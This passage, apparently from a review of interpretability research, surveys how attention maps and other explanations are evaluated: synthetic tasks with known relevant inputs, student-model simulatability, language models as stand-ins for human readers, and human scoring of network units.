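Tropeano and colleagues similarly found that as they removed layers, overlap with human markings stayed broadly stable while comprehensiveness and sufficiency varied substantially. Their human data covered only 23 texts per dataset, and the annotators often disagreed with each other.

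People finding a map odd doesn't refute a deletion test that favors it. But a map that passes the test may still not help anyone understand the model. Serrano and Smith found that some models changed their decision only after losing a large share of several hundred attended words. A list of all those words might be faithful, but few readers could make sense of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps users achieve their goal, as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

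A faithfulness test is harder to check without human judges. When deletion and replacement disagree about Llama-3.2, asking people which result looks right would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Researchers need cases where they already know what the model must have used, such as the artificial reviews with a single informative word.

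## Test data in which the relevant part is known

Researchers who generate their own test data can decide which part of each input determines the right answer. They can then check automatically whether an attention map is right, without recording where people look or altering the input. People can also annotate the relevant parts of photographs, but a program can generate any number of examples with those parts already labeled.

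### Sets of items with one label

A microscope slide of a tumor is too large for a network to process whole, so researchers cut it into patches. Often they know only whether the slide contains cancer, not which patches do. Learning from such labels is called multiple-instance learning. The model receives a set of items with one label for the whole set. In the standard version, a set is positive if at least one of its items is positive.

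A network with attention gives each item in a set a weight, and a pathologist might hope that the image patches with the highest weights are the cancerous ones. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, tested whether important items get the highest weights, using artificial sets in which they knew which items were important. The networks learned only from the labels of whole sets. The paper's score, IAUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen important item has a higher attention weight than a randomly chosen unimportant one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

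Suppose the items are five digits, and a set is positive if it contains a 3. The network gives each digit a score, multiplies each score by the digit's attention weight, and calls the set positive if the results add up to more than 0.5.

| Digit | Number | Attention weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

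The total is 1.0, so the network correctly classifies the set as positive, but the map highlights the 7. The 3 has a higher weight than only one of the four other digits, which gives an IAUC of 0.25. Deletion confirms that the map is wrong. Removing the 7 raises the 3's share of the remaining weight to 0.22 and the total to 2.2, while removing the 3 reduces the total to 0. This network recognizes the 3 when it converts the digits into numbers, so its attention doesn't need to give the 3 a high weight.

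Haab and colleagues used three kinds of items: lists of four random numbers, handwritten digits, and protein measurements of single cells from breast tumors. They combined each kind with three rules for labeling a set of items. For digits, a set is positive if it contains a 3 (first rule), both a 3 and a 9 (second rule), or exactly one of the two (third rule). The last two rules have no standard definition of importance, so they counted 3s and 9s as important in both.

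Each set had 250 items. For each of the nine datasets, the five most accurate network designs were each trained 100 times with different random seeds, producing 4,500 networks, far too many for user studies.

An IAUC below 0.65 counted as a failure. The last two columns show how often attention failed after the weights of 20 networks were averaged.

| Items and rule | Mean IAUC | Failures, single networks | Failures, 20 of one design | Failures, 20 of several designs |
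|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, one type | 0.75 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Random numbers, both types | 0.59 | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Random numbers, exactly one | 0.72 | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, one type | 0.80 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, both types | 0.69 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits, exactly one | 0.84 | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells, one type | 0.76 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells, both types | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
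| Cells, exactly one | 0.77 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

Attention usually ranked the items better than chance. The random numbers overlap between types, so even an ideal ranking would score only about 0.92 on the first task.

The failures are hard to notice because accuracy stays high. On the first task, all the networks had a validation accuracy of 100 percent, but their IAUC varied widely. For one design on the "exactly one" digit task, IAUC differed by 0.83 among the most accurate tenth of the networks. The worst of them therefore scored at most 0.17 and ranked most pairs of items in the wrong order. The average rank correlation between accuracy and IAUC was between −0.03 and 0.12 on the digit and cell tasks, but 0.50 and 0.65 on two of the random-number tasks.

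One likely reason is that these sets contain so many important items. In the first task, about 125 of the 250 items in a positive set are important. If a network weights all items equally, the average of the lists is about 0.5 in each position for a positive set and about 0 for a negative one, varying randomly by only about 0.07. The network can therefore classify the sets almost perfectly without selecting any items. Haab and colleagues report that their results also held for other proportions, except in very small sets or sets in which some type of item was extremely rare. A slide with a few cancerous patches may be such an exception.

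Averaging the attention of 20 networks of several designs eliminated the failures on seven of the nine tasks. The average helps a biologist who wants to know which cells matter, but it is less useful for checking a particular network, because it can look right when that network's own attention is wrong.

### One relevant segment

Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, removed this redundancy. In their task, selective dependence classification, only one segment of the input, the foreground, determines the label. The other segments are random background. A focus network f gives each segment xⱼ a score, and a classification network g sees only the weighted sum:

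output = softmax(g(Σⱼ αⱼ xⱼ))

Softmax converts the scores into attention weights αⱼ, and it also produces the class probabilities. The interpretability score, FT ("focus true"), is the share of inputs for which the foreground segment has the highest attention weight. With nine segments, picking one at random would give an FT of about 11 percent.

Pandey and colleagues first trained small networks on points in a plane. They found three ways in which a network could reach 100 percent accuracy with an FT of only about 70 percent:

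- The focus network scored two of the three foreground classes above the background and the third below it. For the third class, the weighted sum was mostly background, and the classification network learned to give such sums the third label. A better solution existed, but training did not find it.
- The focus network was too simple to separate foreground from background, and the classification network compensated for its mistakes.
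- The classification network could identify the class from a plain average of all nine segments, so the focus network had little reason to improve.

In the first case, a faithful explanation for the third class would be that no segment looks like the other two classes. No single segment can show this. Marking the map wrong is therefore fair if the reader wants to find the foreground, but it is weaker evidence about whether the map reflects the network's reasoning.

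The next test used mosaics of nine small photographs. The foreground photograph showed a car, a plane or a bird, and the background photographs came from seven other classes. With ordinary attention, accuracy was 95.0 percent, and the foreground photograph received the highest weight in 79.8 percent of the mosaics (FT). So for at least 15 percent of the mosaics, the network gave the right answer while giving a background photograph the highest weight.

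Sparsemax, which replaces the usual formula and can set weights to exactly zero, raised FT to 91.4 percent, with an accuracy of 95.8 percent. But the advantage disappeared when the network combined features from a later layer instead of the photographs. FT was then 85.5 percent with sparsemax and 86.2 percent with ordinary attention. In the original setup, penalizing spread-out weights in ordinary attention hardly changed FT.

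Pandey and colleagues also noticed that attention was usually spread out when a network gave the right answer with the wrong focus. A developer can look for this warning sign even in data where the relevant segment is unknown.

### Two uses of CLEVR's scene data

CLEVR's generator records where every object is, so researchers can use the dataset to score attention in more complex tasks. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, built a network from small modules that each perform one operation, such as finding metal objects. Most modules output an attention mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each position in the image. These values don't have to sum to 1, so two metal cubes can both get a value of 1.

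One test on 1,000 images and 10,000 questions checked whether the center of each attended region was on the right object. Recall is the share of the right objects that the network found, and precision is the share of attended regions whose center was on a right object.

| Version | Accuracy on CLEVR | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| With a penalty on total attention | 98.5% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
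| With the penalty and a finer image grid | 99.1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The penalty more than doubled precision, while accuracy hardly changed. Most of the errors had been faint attention on the empty background, which later modules could ignore. Measured only on objects, precision was already 0.95 without the penalty. The penalty therefore mainly made the masks easier to read. It also avoided the performance loss that Kim and Lee saw when they penalized movement.

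The masks also revealed a fault. Mascharka and colleagues trained a version on images in which cubes had only four of the eight colors and cylinders had the other four. Accuracy was 98.8 percent on new images with these combinations and 75.4 percent when the colors were swapped. In one example, the mask for "cube" missed a cyan cube and partly covered a brown cylinder. Someone who saw that mask could predict further mistakes, which is closer to understanding the model than a high precision score. But these networks had an unusual advantage, because their training included the correct sequence of operations for each question.

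*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses the generator to test attribution methods on a network without attention. Its benchmark has 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 questions that are more complex, and it records the exact pixels of the objects relevant to each question. One score, mass accuracy, is the share of the attribution map's total that falls on those pixels, much like GQA's grounding score. The other, rank accuracy, takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the object covers and gives the share of them that are on the object. If the object covers 200 pixels and 150 of the top 200 are on it, rank accuracy is 0.75.

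On single-object questions that the network answered correctly, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which traces the output back through the layers, had a mass accuracy of 0.85. Gradient × input scored 0.43, and Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses the last image-processing layer, scored 0.09. These are best cases because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings with the same benchmark. The settings greatly affect the scores. Integrated Gradients, which compares the image with a blank one, scored 0.71 with a gray blank and 0.27 with a black one. Object size also affects the scores, and gradient × input rose to 0.77 on large objects.

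An object's shadow can reveal its shape, but the benchmark counts attention to the shadow as wrong. Arras and colleagues therefore analyzed color questions separately, because the network can answer them only from the object itself. The best method scored 0.87 on these questions, compared with 0.85 overall, so the network probably relied mainly on the objects for the other questions too. But this reasoning is partly circular, because it uses the attribution methods to justify the benchmark that tests them.

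Complex questions have no single correct set of pixels. Arras and colleagues used several definitions, from only the objects that the question must identify uniquely to every object that any operation returns. The best method's mass accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 depending on the definition. A model may also correctly ignore some of these objects, as with Kim and Lee's brown cubes.

### Planted answers in transformers

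Recent studies have applied the approach to transformers. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) tested TransMIL, a transformer for multiple-instance learning, on sets of handwritten digits. In one task, the label depends on whether a set contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. TransMIL classified the sets almost perfectly (area under the curve of 99.5 out of 100). Its attention scored 81.6 out of 100 for finding digits that support the label, but 51.9 when the score also covered digits that count against it. *CAR-MIL* treated low attention as evidence against the label, but irrelevant digits can get low attention too.

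The paper's own method trains a second set of attention weights to change the prediction while staying close to the first set. It raised the combined score to 89.7. For supporting digits alone, it scored 86.8, the same as an ordinary attention network.

Planted answers also show how much the choice of attention head matters. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* describes a 2026 experiment in which each token has a tag and the model should use tokens whose tag matches the query. Of the four heads, two attended almost entirely to matching tokens, one attended more to tokens with the opposite tag, and one attended to both almost equally. A researcher could call this model's attention right, wrong or uninformative depending on which head they examined. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) studied a simpler model with one attention layer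 and found that the tokens that best distinguished positive from negative sequences got the highest weights.

Pretrained language models allow a similar test if the text contains a known pattern. When A B occurs in the text and A appears again later, an "induction" head attends to B, which helps the model predict that B will follow again. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) multiplies a head's attention to such a target by T − k, where T is the number of tokens and k the number of targets. With 101 tokens and one target, a head that gives the target 0.6 of its attention scores 60, above the threshold of 30 for assigning a head to a type. This test identifies what a head attends to, but not whether the model's answer depends on it.

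### From generated data to real models

Generated data can expose failures with little effort, but a map that highlights the wrong part of the input is clear evidence of failure only if the model could not have reached its answer another way. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that a trained model may not use the features the data's designer intended, so it pairs generated data with handcrafted models. This makes the correct explanation certain, but the models being tested are not trained ones.

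Results on simple data may not carry over to real data either. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*, Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026) tested three attention methods, including TransMIL, on 21,744 head CT scans in which every slice is labeled for bleeding. None of the methods identified the slices with bleeding better than a fixed curve that gives the middle slices the most weight and ignores the image. Attention that highlights the right handwritten digits is therefore weak evidence that a medical model's attention will highlight the right slice.

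Even when attention falls on the correct location, it doesn't show what the model used there, as with the model that attends to an apple but always answers "red". Many of the networks of Haab and colleagues are equally accurate but differ in IAUC, so they would be useful in user studies of how much location helps.

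## Model readers in place of human readers

Some proxies keep the task from a user study, usually predicting a model's output, but give it to a second model instead of a person. Unlike deletion tests and generated data, these proxies measure attention by having a reader use it to understand a model. The second model can be a network trained for the task or a general language model with written instructions. Either can process thousands of explanations at little cost. But the score measures interpretability only if the explanations that help the second model also help people.

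### Training a student to imitate a teacher

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat explanations as teaching material. The model under study is the teacher, and a second model, the student, learns to predict the teacher's outputs. One copy of the student trains on inputs and the teacher's outputs. Another copy also receives an explanation of each output. Both copies then predict the teacher's outputs for new inputs, this time without explanations. If S(x) is the student's output for input x and T(x) is the teacher's, the student's accuracy on m new inputs is

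A(S, T) = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[S(xᵢ) = T(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. The score of the explanations is

A(S trained with explanations, T) − A(S trained without explanations, T)

If the student matches the teacher on 915 of 1,000 reviews without explanations and on 939 with them, the explanations raise agreement by 2.4 percentage points.

Pruthi and colleagues use highlighted words as explanations and let the student learn from them in two ways. An attention penalty increases the student's training loss when its attention differs from the highlights. An extra task has the student predict which words the explanation highlights, and this works even for students without attention.

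A complete list of the teacher's parameters would let a student model copy the teacher perfectly, but no person could understand it. Pruthi and colleagues therefore accept only formats that people can read, and they include students whose design differs from the teacher's. These restrictions limit the format of the explanations, but not how many explained examples the student needs. Their students learn from up to 8,000 film reviews, whereas the human participants in Hase and Bansal's study saw 16 or 32 examples.

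### Label leakage

Pruthi and colleagues withhold explanations during the test because an explanation can give away the output, a problem known as label leakage. For example, a method might highlight the first word of a review when the model classifies the review as positive and the second word when it classifies it as negative. A reader who notices this can predict every output without learning anything about how the model works. Genuine explanations can also leak the output, since a map that shades "dull" gives away a negative classification.

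An alternative is to show explanations during the test and correct the score afterwards. Hase, Zhang and colleagues proposed such a correction in 2020, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). As Pruthi and colleagues describe it, a separate model first tries to predict each output from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the example counts as leaking. The final score gives the leaking and non-leaking examples equal weight, however many there are of each:

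LAS = ½ (gain on leaking examples + gain on non-leaking examples)

The gain is the reader's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak. Explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 100 percent on those 900 examples and lower it from 70 to 65 percent on the other 100. The ordinary average gain is 17.5 points (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5), but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is 7.5 points ((20 − 5)/2).

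Pruthi and colleagues object that the correction fails when nearly all explanations leak. If all of them leak, the score is undefined because there are no non-leaking examples. If 999 of 1,000 leak, the one remaining example determines half of the score. With the same 20-point gain on the leaking examples, LAS is 60 if the explanation corrects the reader's prediction for that example, 10 if it makes no difference and −40 if it turns a right prediction into a wrong one. Withholding explanations during the test avoids this problem.

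### Attention among seven attribution methods

The teacher in the main experiment was BERT, a transformer, trained to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. Seven attribution methods each highlighted the 10 percent of words they ranked as most important. Pruthi and colleagues also tested random highlights and "trivial" ones, which encode the output in their position, as in the example above. The table shows how often, in percent, the students matched the teacher in three of the conditions that *Evaluating Explanations* reports.

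| Highlights from | BERT student, attention penalty, 1,000 reviews | BERT student, extra task, 4,000 reviews | LSTM student, extra task, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 91.5 | 93.6 | 71.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 94.1 | 75.8 |
| Trivial pattern | 82.8 | 93.4 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 77.1 |
| Gradient norm | 91.6 | 94.3 | 77.3 |
| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 94.4 | 77.0 |
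| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 92.0 | 74.8 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 94.1 | 79.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.1 |

Attention ranked first in five of the seven combinations of student and training method, second in one and third in one. It also did well with the extra task, even for the LSTM student in the last column, which has no attention. This suggests that its high ranking isn't only due to the attention penalty, which might favor attention because it acts on the student's own attention.

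The LSTM results also show why random highlights are a better baseline than no explanation. Attention raised the student's accuracy by 7.0 points and random words raised it by 4.7, so much of the improvement seems to come from the extra task rather than the choice of words.

The ranking of the methods depends somewhat on the student. The average Kendall's tau between rankings from different combinations was 0.52, meaning two combinations agreed on the order of about three quarters of method pairs. Agreement with comprehensiveness and sufficiency was lower, at 0.39. LIME did best on both but gave most students little help. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to LIME's use of texts with missing words, which resemble those in the deletion tests.

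Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether better highlights give better scores, using passages that people had marked in film reviews. With 600 reviews and the attention penalty, these markings raised a student model's accuracy from 75.5 to 81.5 percent. When they deleted more and more of the markings at random, accuracy tended to fall (a correlation of −0.72). The score therefore responds to the quality of the highlights, at least when quality is measured by how much of the human marking remains. This doesn't show that the same highlights would help a human student.

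### A check with 30 crowdworkers

Pruthi and colleagues also tried the task on people. They divided 30 crowdworkers into three groups, who saw highlights chosen by attention, by LIME or at random. Each worker studied 40 reviews with highlights and the teacher's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 20 new reviews without highlights. The teacher classified 93.5 percent of reviews correctly, but half of the reviews in the study were ones it had misclassified, so workers couldn't succeed just by judging the reviews themselves.

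The workers with random highlights did best, at 75.0 percent, compared with 69.0 percent for those with attention and 68.0 percent for those with LIME. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The study was too small to confirm or refute the ranking from the student models. If the groups were equal in size, each made 200 predictions, and a difference of almost 9 points could easily be due to chance. The differences between methods were much smaller for the BERT students. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference, a study would need more than 8,000 predictions per method, or over 400 workers in each group. Even so, the group with random highlights came first, which is not encouraging.

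*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that the student score was not meant to reproduce a user study, and cites the difference between the human and automated results as confirmation that it doesn't. The paper's own method also trains a model as the reader, but is meant to give that model the same information a participant would see.

### Prompting a language model

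A prompted language model can do the task much as a participant does. It reads the instructions and a few examples, then answers without further training.

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, use this approach to compare concept explanations. These explain an output with concepts, meaning patterns in the model's internal vectors, instead of individual input words. In one version, the explanation describes each concept by the five words that activate it most. The test has three phases:

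1. The language model reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. It may then see example texts with the outputs of the model under study, sometimes with the concepts that were important for each one.
3. It predicts the outputs for new texts without explanations for them, so that the explanations cannot leak the labels.

Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of the test with GPT-4o-mini for about 7 dollars. The 400-question user study calculated earlier would cost 100 dollars for a single model. Non-negative matrix factorization, a method that builds each internal vector by adding up parts, gave the most helpful concepts overall. Two other common methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation.

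The explanations helped only when GPT-4o-mini could not solve the task without them. On one dataset, the model under study predicts people's professions from short biographies. When the classes had their real names, such as "Surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference, probably because GPT-4o-mini worked out the profession from the text. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels like "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. People can take the same shortcut on CLEVR, but experimenters can't hide the meaning of "cube" from them as easily.

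Two other language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, ranked the explanations almost exactly as GPT-4o-mini did. On the tests that all three completed, each Gemini model reversed GPT-4o-mini's order for only one of the 21 pairs, for a Kendall's tau of 0.90. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one model. But language models learn from similar text and may share biases, so their agreement is weak evidence about people. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the explanations similarly.

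Different kinds of model readers can also score the same explanations differently. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* scored explanations using trained student models and a prompted language model, which both had to predict answers after a change to the input. For explanations that put attribution scores into template sentences, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was weak or negative. Such an explanation can therefore score well with one model reader and poorly with another, and there is no human result to show which score is more accurate.

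### Two direct comparisons with people

*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with people on a simple task. A network classifies an iris flower as one of two species from the length and width of its petals and sepals. The reader, a person or a language model, sees these measurements with either a LIME explanation, one based on similar flowers, or none, and predicts the network's label. The reader also rates from 1 to 5 how understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and trustworthy the explanation is.

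People, GPT-4o and the smaller model Mistral all did this task. The study had 38 participants, counting both people and language models. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models rate explanations effectively but are not yet ready to replace human judges.

Ratings are the less useful part of the task to automate, since Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings did not appear to predict how much an explanation helped them. A reader can label many of the flowers without the explanation, because the instructions give the average measurements of each species and language models have almost certainly seen the iris data, a standard teaching example, in training. The hypothesis was that language models and people would not differ significantly, but in a small study, finding no significant difference would be only weak evidence that the two are interchangeable.

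*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tests explanations that a language model writes for its own answers, either as a chain of thought beforehand or as a justification afterwards. The reader sees a yes-or-no question, such as whether all birds fly, with the model's answer, and predicts its answer to a modified question, such as whether some birds fly. Two language models served as readers for explanations from three models, and twenty-eight people did so for a sample of GPT-4's explanations.

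| Reader | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.4% | 63.4% | 2.0 points |
| Stronger language model | | | 14.9 to 15.6 points |
| Weaker language model | | | 30.2 to 31.5 points |

The language models appear to benefit from explanations 7 to 16 times as much as people do, but the figures come from different sets of questions. The language models could also decline to guess, while people had to choose yes or no. On one type of question, the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was 40.5 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, presumably because it often gave no prediction. Part of its gain may therefore come from guessing more often rather than from understanding the other model better.

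The gain in people's accuracy is small enough to be chance, since each of the two accuracies comes from 700 predictions and has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. But the explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would also call police work dangerous.

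On the questions that people answered, the language model made the same prediction as they did about 60 percent of the time, with or without explanations. Even if their mistakes were independent, people who are correct on about 63 percent of the questions and a language model that is correct on about 80 percent would agree on about 58 percent (0.63 × 0.80 + 0.37 × 0.20). The language model is therefore a poor guide to what a person will predict for a particular question.

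### When the order of explanations survives

A researcher choosing between explanation methods only needs to know which one helps people most, so a language model can be useful without matching people's individual answers. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) therefore compares how language models and people rank explanations.

They start with the average result H(a) that people achieve with explanation a. A language model's average M(a) differs from it by some error e(a):

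M(a) = H(a) + e(a)

If people do better with explanation a than with explanation b, then H(a) − H(b) is positive. The corresponding difference for the language model is

M(a) − M(b) = [H(a) − H(b)] + [e(a) − e(b)]

This is also positive, so the order is the same, whenever

|e(a) − e(b)| < H(a) − H(b)

The errors can be large, as long as they are similar for both explanations. In one of the human studies that Kenny and colleagues use, people answered 63.6 percent of questions correctly after counterfactual explanations and 61.4 percent after causal ones, a gap of 2.2 points. The table shows possible results for three imaginary language models.

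| Error with counterfactual explanations | Error with causal explanations | Model's two results | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +21 | 83.6 and 82.4 | Same as people's |
| +20 | +23 | 83.6 and 84.4 | Reversed |
| +23 | +20 | 86.6 and 81.4 | Same as people's |

The first model meets the condition because its errors differ by only 1 point. The other two don't, because their errors differ by 3 points. The third still gets the order right because its errors widen the gap. Meeting the condition therefore guarantees the right order but isn't necessary for it.

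Researchers can't use the condition to decide in advance whether to trust a language model, because calculating the errors requires the human results. It does show that the method is riskiest when two explanations help people almost equally. Kenny and colleagues found some support for this in 26 comparisons between pairs of explanations. The larger the difference was for people, the more language models tended to reproduce the order, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The comparisons overlap, though, and 14 of them come from a single study.

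### Five human studies and fourteen language models

Kenny and colleagues adapted five published studies with people for language models:

- **Teaching.** Warren and colleagues (2024) taught people to predict blood alcohol content. People learned most from counterfactual explanations, less from causal ones and least without explanations.
- **Reliance on advice.** Valerie Chen and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether someone had a high income. People did best when they saw an AI system's advice and similar cases, less well without advice and worst with advice and a list of important features.
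- **Film recommendations.** Herlocker and colleagues (2000) asked how likely people were to watch a film after reading why a system recommended it. Kenny and colleagues used 6 of the 21 explanations.
- **Model improvement.** Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) asked 70 healthcare professionals to improve a model by changing its training data. They did best with a display that combined information about the data and the model, less well with information about the data alone and worst with information about the model alone.
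- **Loan applications.** Tominaga and colleagues (2024) showed people whose loan application had been rejected in a fictional scenario what they could change to get the loan, and asked whether they would do it. People were less willing to make larger changes.

The fourteen language models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. For each study, Kenny and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is based on how much each item's position differs between the two rankings.

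| Study | Conditions | Models with exactly the human order | Average correlation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 3 | 8 of 14 | 0.71 | −0.50, 1.00 |
| Reliance on advice | 3 | 4 of 14 | 0.67 | 0.50, 1.00 |
| Film recommendations | 6 | 0 of 14 | 0.76 | 0.41, 0.90 |
| Model improvement | 3 | 6 of 14 | 0.57 | −0.50, 1.00 |
| Loan applications | does not apply | does not apply | 0.51 | 0.15, 0.76 |

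All the averages are positive, so the language models did better than random guessing. The figure for loan applications shows that the language models, like people, were less willing to make larger changes. It doesn't measure agreement with a human ranking, but Kenny and colleagues give it the same weight as the others in each model's overall score.

Of the four studies with a human ranking, model improvement showed the weakest agreement. Twelve of the fourteen correlations were positive, but only five had a confidence interval entirely above zero. Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet each had a correlation of −0.50. Kenny and colleagues point out that the differences between conditions were small in the original study and that the types of explanation overlapped, since the combined display contains the other two.

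The task was also difficult for the language models, which each had five attempts to improve a diabetes classifier. In a sample of 420 fourth attempts, only 40 beat the best previous result, and 88 responses contradicted the numbers the language model had received. The classifier's accuracy was measured on 116 patients, so one more correct diagnosis raised it by 0.86 percentage points. Nearly half of the 40 improvements were exactly this size, so the ranking of the three displays can easily depend on a few patients.

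### What the correlations leave out

With three conditions and no ties, Spearman's correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random ranking has an even chance of a positive correlation. A random ranking has a one in six chance of an exact match, so about two or three of the fourteen models would match exactly by chance. On the teaching study, eight did, which is well above that. But the models are not independent, since several come from the same company and all learn from similar text.

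The small number of conditions also makes it hard to say which language model is the best substitute for people. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall score, 0.88, while the larger GPT-5 scored 0.71. In a study with three conditions, swapping two adjacent conditions in an otherwise correct ranking lowers the correlation by 0.5 and the overall score by 0.1. Two such swaps would lower the overall score by 0.2, which is more than the 0.17 difference between the two models.

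The confidence intervals don't account for uncertainty in the human ranking. To calculate them, Kenny and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from a language model's answers and recalculated its ranking, but they always compared it with the same human ranking. Another group of people might produce a different one. In the teaching study, the three conditions are only 2.2 and 2.4 points apart. If those are the true differences and each average has a standard error of 2 points, a repeat of the human study would put the conditions in a different order about two times in five. A language model that has a correlation of 1 with one human study, and a narrow interval, may therefore agree less well with the next.

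Kenny and colleagues also had to change the tasks because some original materials no longer existed. They used German credit data in place of the Japanese loan scenario and rebuilt the cases for the reliance study. They excluded a second reliance dataset from the main analysis because the language models did so well without help that explanations could hardly matter. The exclusion was reasonable, but they decided on it after seeing the results, and it removes a case where the method works badly.

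Language models may have been trained on the published studies, so they could reproduce the human results from memory. For the teaching study, Kenny and colleagues avoided this by inventing a new task with unnamed variables. For the film study, they asked GPT-4o what ratings people had given the explanations, and its answers correlated weakly with the real ratings (0.21). This is some evidence against memorization, but they note that a model may fail to reproduce a result on request and still be influenced by it. The film study is from 2000 and had the highest average agreement of the five studies.

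### Attention maps and user testing

None of the five human studies showed people an attention map. The closest thing to one was the list of important features shown in the reliance and model-improvement studies. Of the comparisons between model readers and people described here, only the study with 30 crowdworkers included attention, and it found no significant difference between attention, LIME and random highlights.

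Even a study with attention maps would need to consider how the maps are presented. Kenny and colleagues gave feature attributions to the language models as text with numbers. People see shading instead, and Schuff and colleagues found that word length distorts how important a word looks. A language model that reads "dull: 0.81" can't make this mistake, so it could rate a map as clear when people misread it. The comparison would be fairer if the language model received the same image as the participants, though it might then misread the image in its own ways.

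Kenny and colleagues expect their method to complement user testing, "not to replace" it. They suggest including a condition without explanations, using language models from several families and repeating the test with differently worded instructions. Researchers can then try the most promising explanations on people. Kenny and colleagues also warn that relying on language models alone could favor explanations that work for models but fail the people affected by a decision. A shortlist made this way is most useful when it contains clearly different types of explanation. Two attention maps that differ only in how the model was trained may help people almost equally, and in that case the language model's preference is weak evidence of which map people would prefer.

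## Scoring the interpretability of single units

The human studies that Kenny and colleagues used compare at most six explanations, which is little data for testing a proxy. Researchers have much more human data about single units. A unit is one neuron, channel or learned feature inside a network, and an input activates it by giving it a high value. A unit is interpretable if a person can work out what kind of input activates it.

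Many of a transformer's units are in its feedforward layers, which process each position separately after attention has combined information from several positions. Scores for units can therefore cover a part of the network that attention maps do not show.

### Choosing the image that activates a unit

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked crowd workers to judge units from nine image-classification networks. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant also saw two new images, one of each kind, and had to pick the one that activated the unit more.

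If the nine strong images all show stripes and one of the new images shows a zebra, the choice is easy. If the strong images have nothing visible in common, the participant has to guess. A unit's human score is the share of right answers, so guessing gives 0.5 on average.

About 30 people judged each unit. Participants gave more than 130,000 responses for 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all quality checks. Participants had to pass practice trials first, and questions with obvious answers were mixed in with the real ones to identify people who weren't paying attention.

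Two of the nine networks, ViT-B and Clip ViT-B, are transformers, and the experiment covered only their feedforward layers. The other seven are convolutional networks, which detect patterns by sliding small filters across the image. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

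Scale made no practical difference to interpretability. People were right about 80 percent of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and ConvNeXt and the transformers were harder to interpret.

The 80 percent score came from a test in which the new images were among the most extreme in the whole dataset. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the experiment on two networks with new images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though these images still activate the unit more than almost all others do. Participants had learned to recognize the images that activate a unit most, but they knew much less about its behavior in general. Units that were easy in the first version were not necessarily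 easy in the harder ones.

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel therefore published their data so that others could develop an automatic score. They tried two simple measures, how concentrated a unit's activation is within the image and how rarely the unit is active, but neither predicted the human scores.

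### Replacing the participant with image similarity

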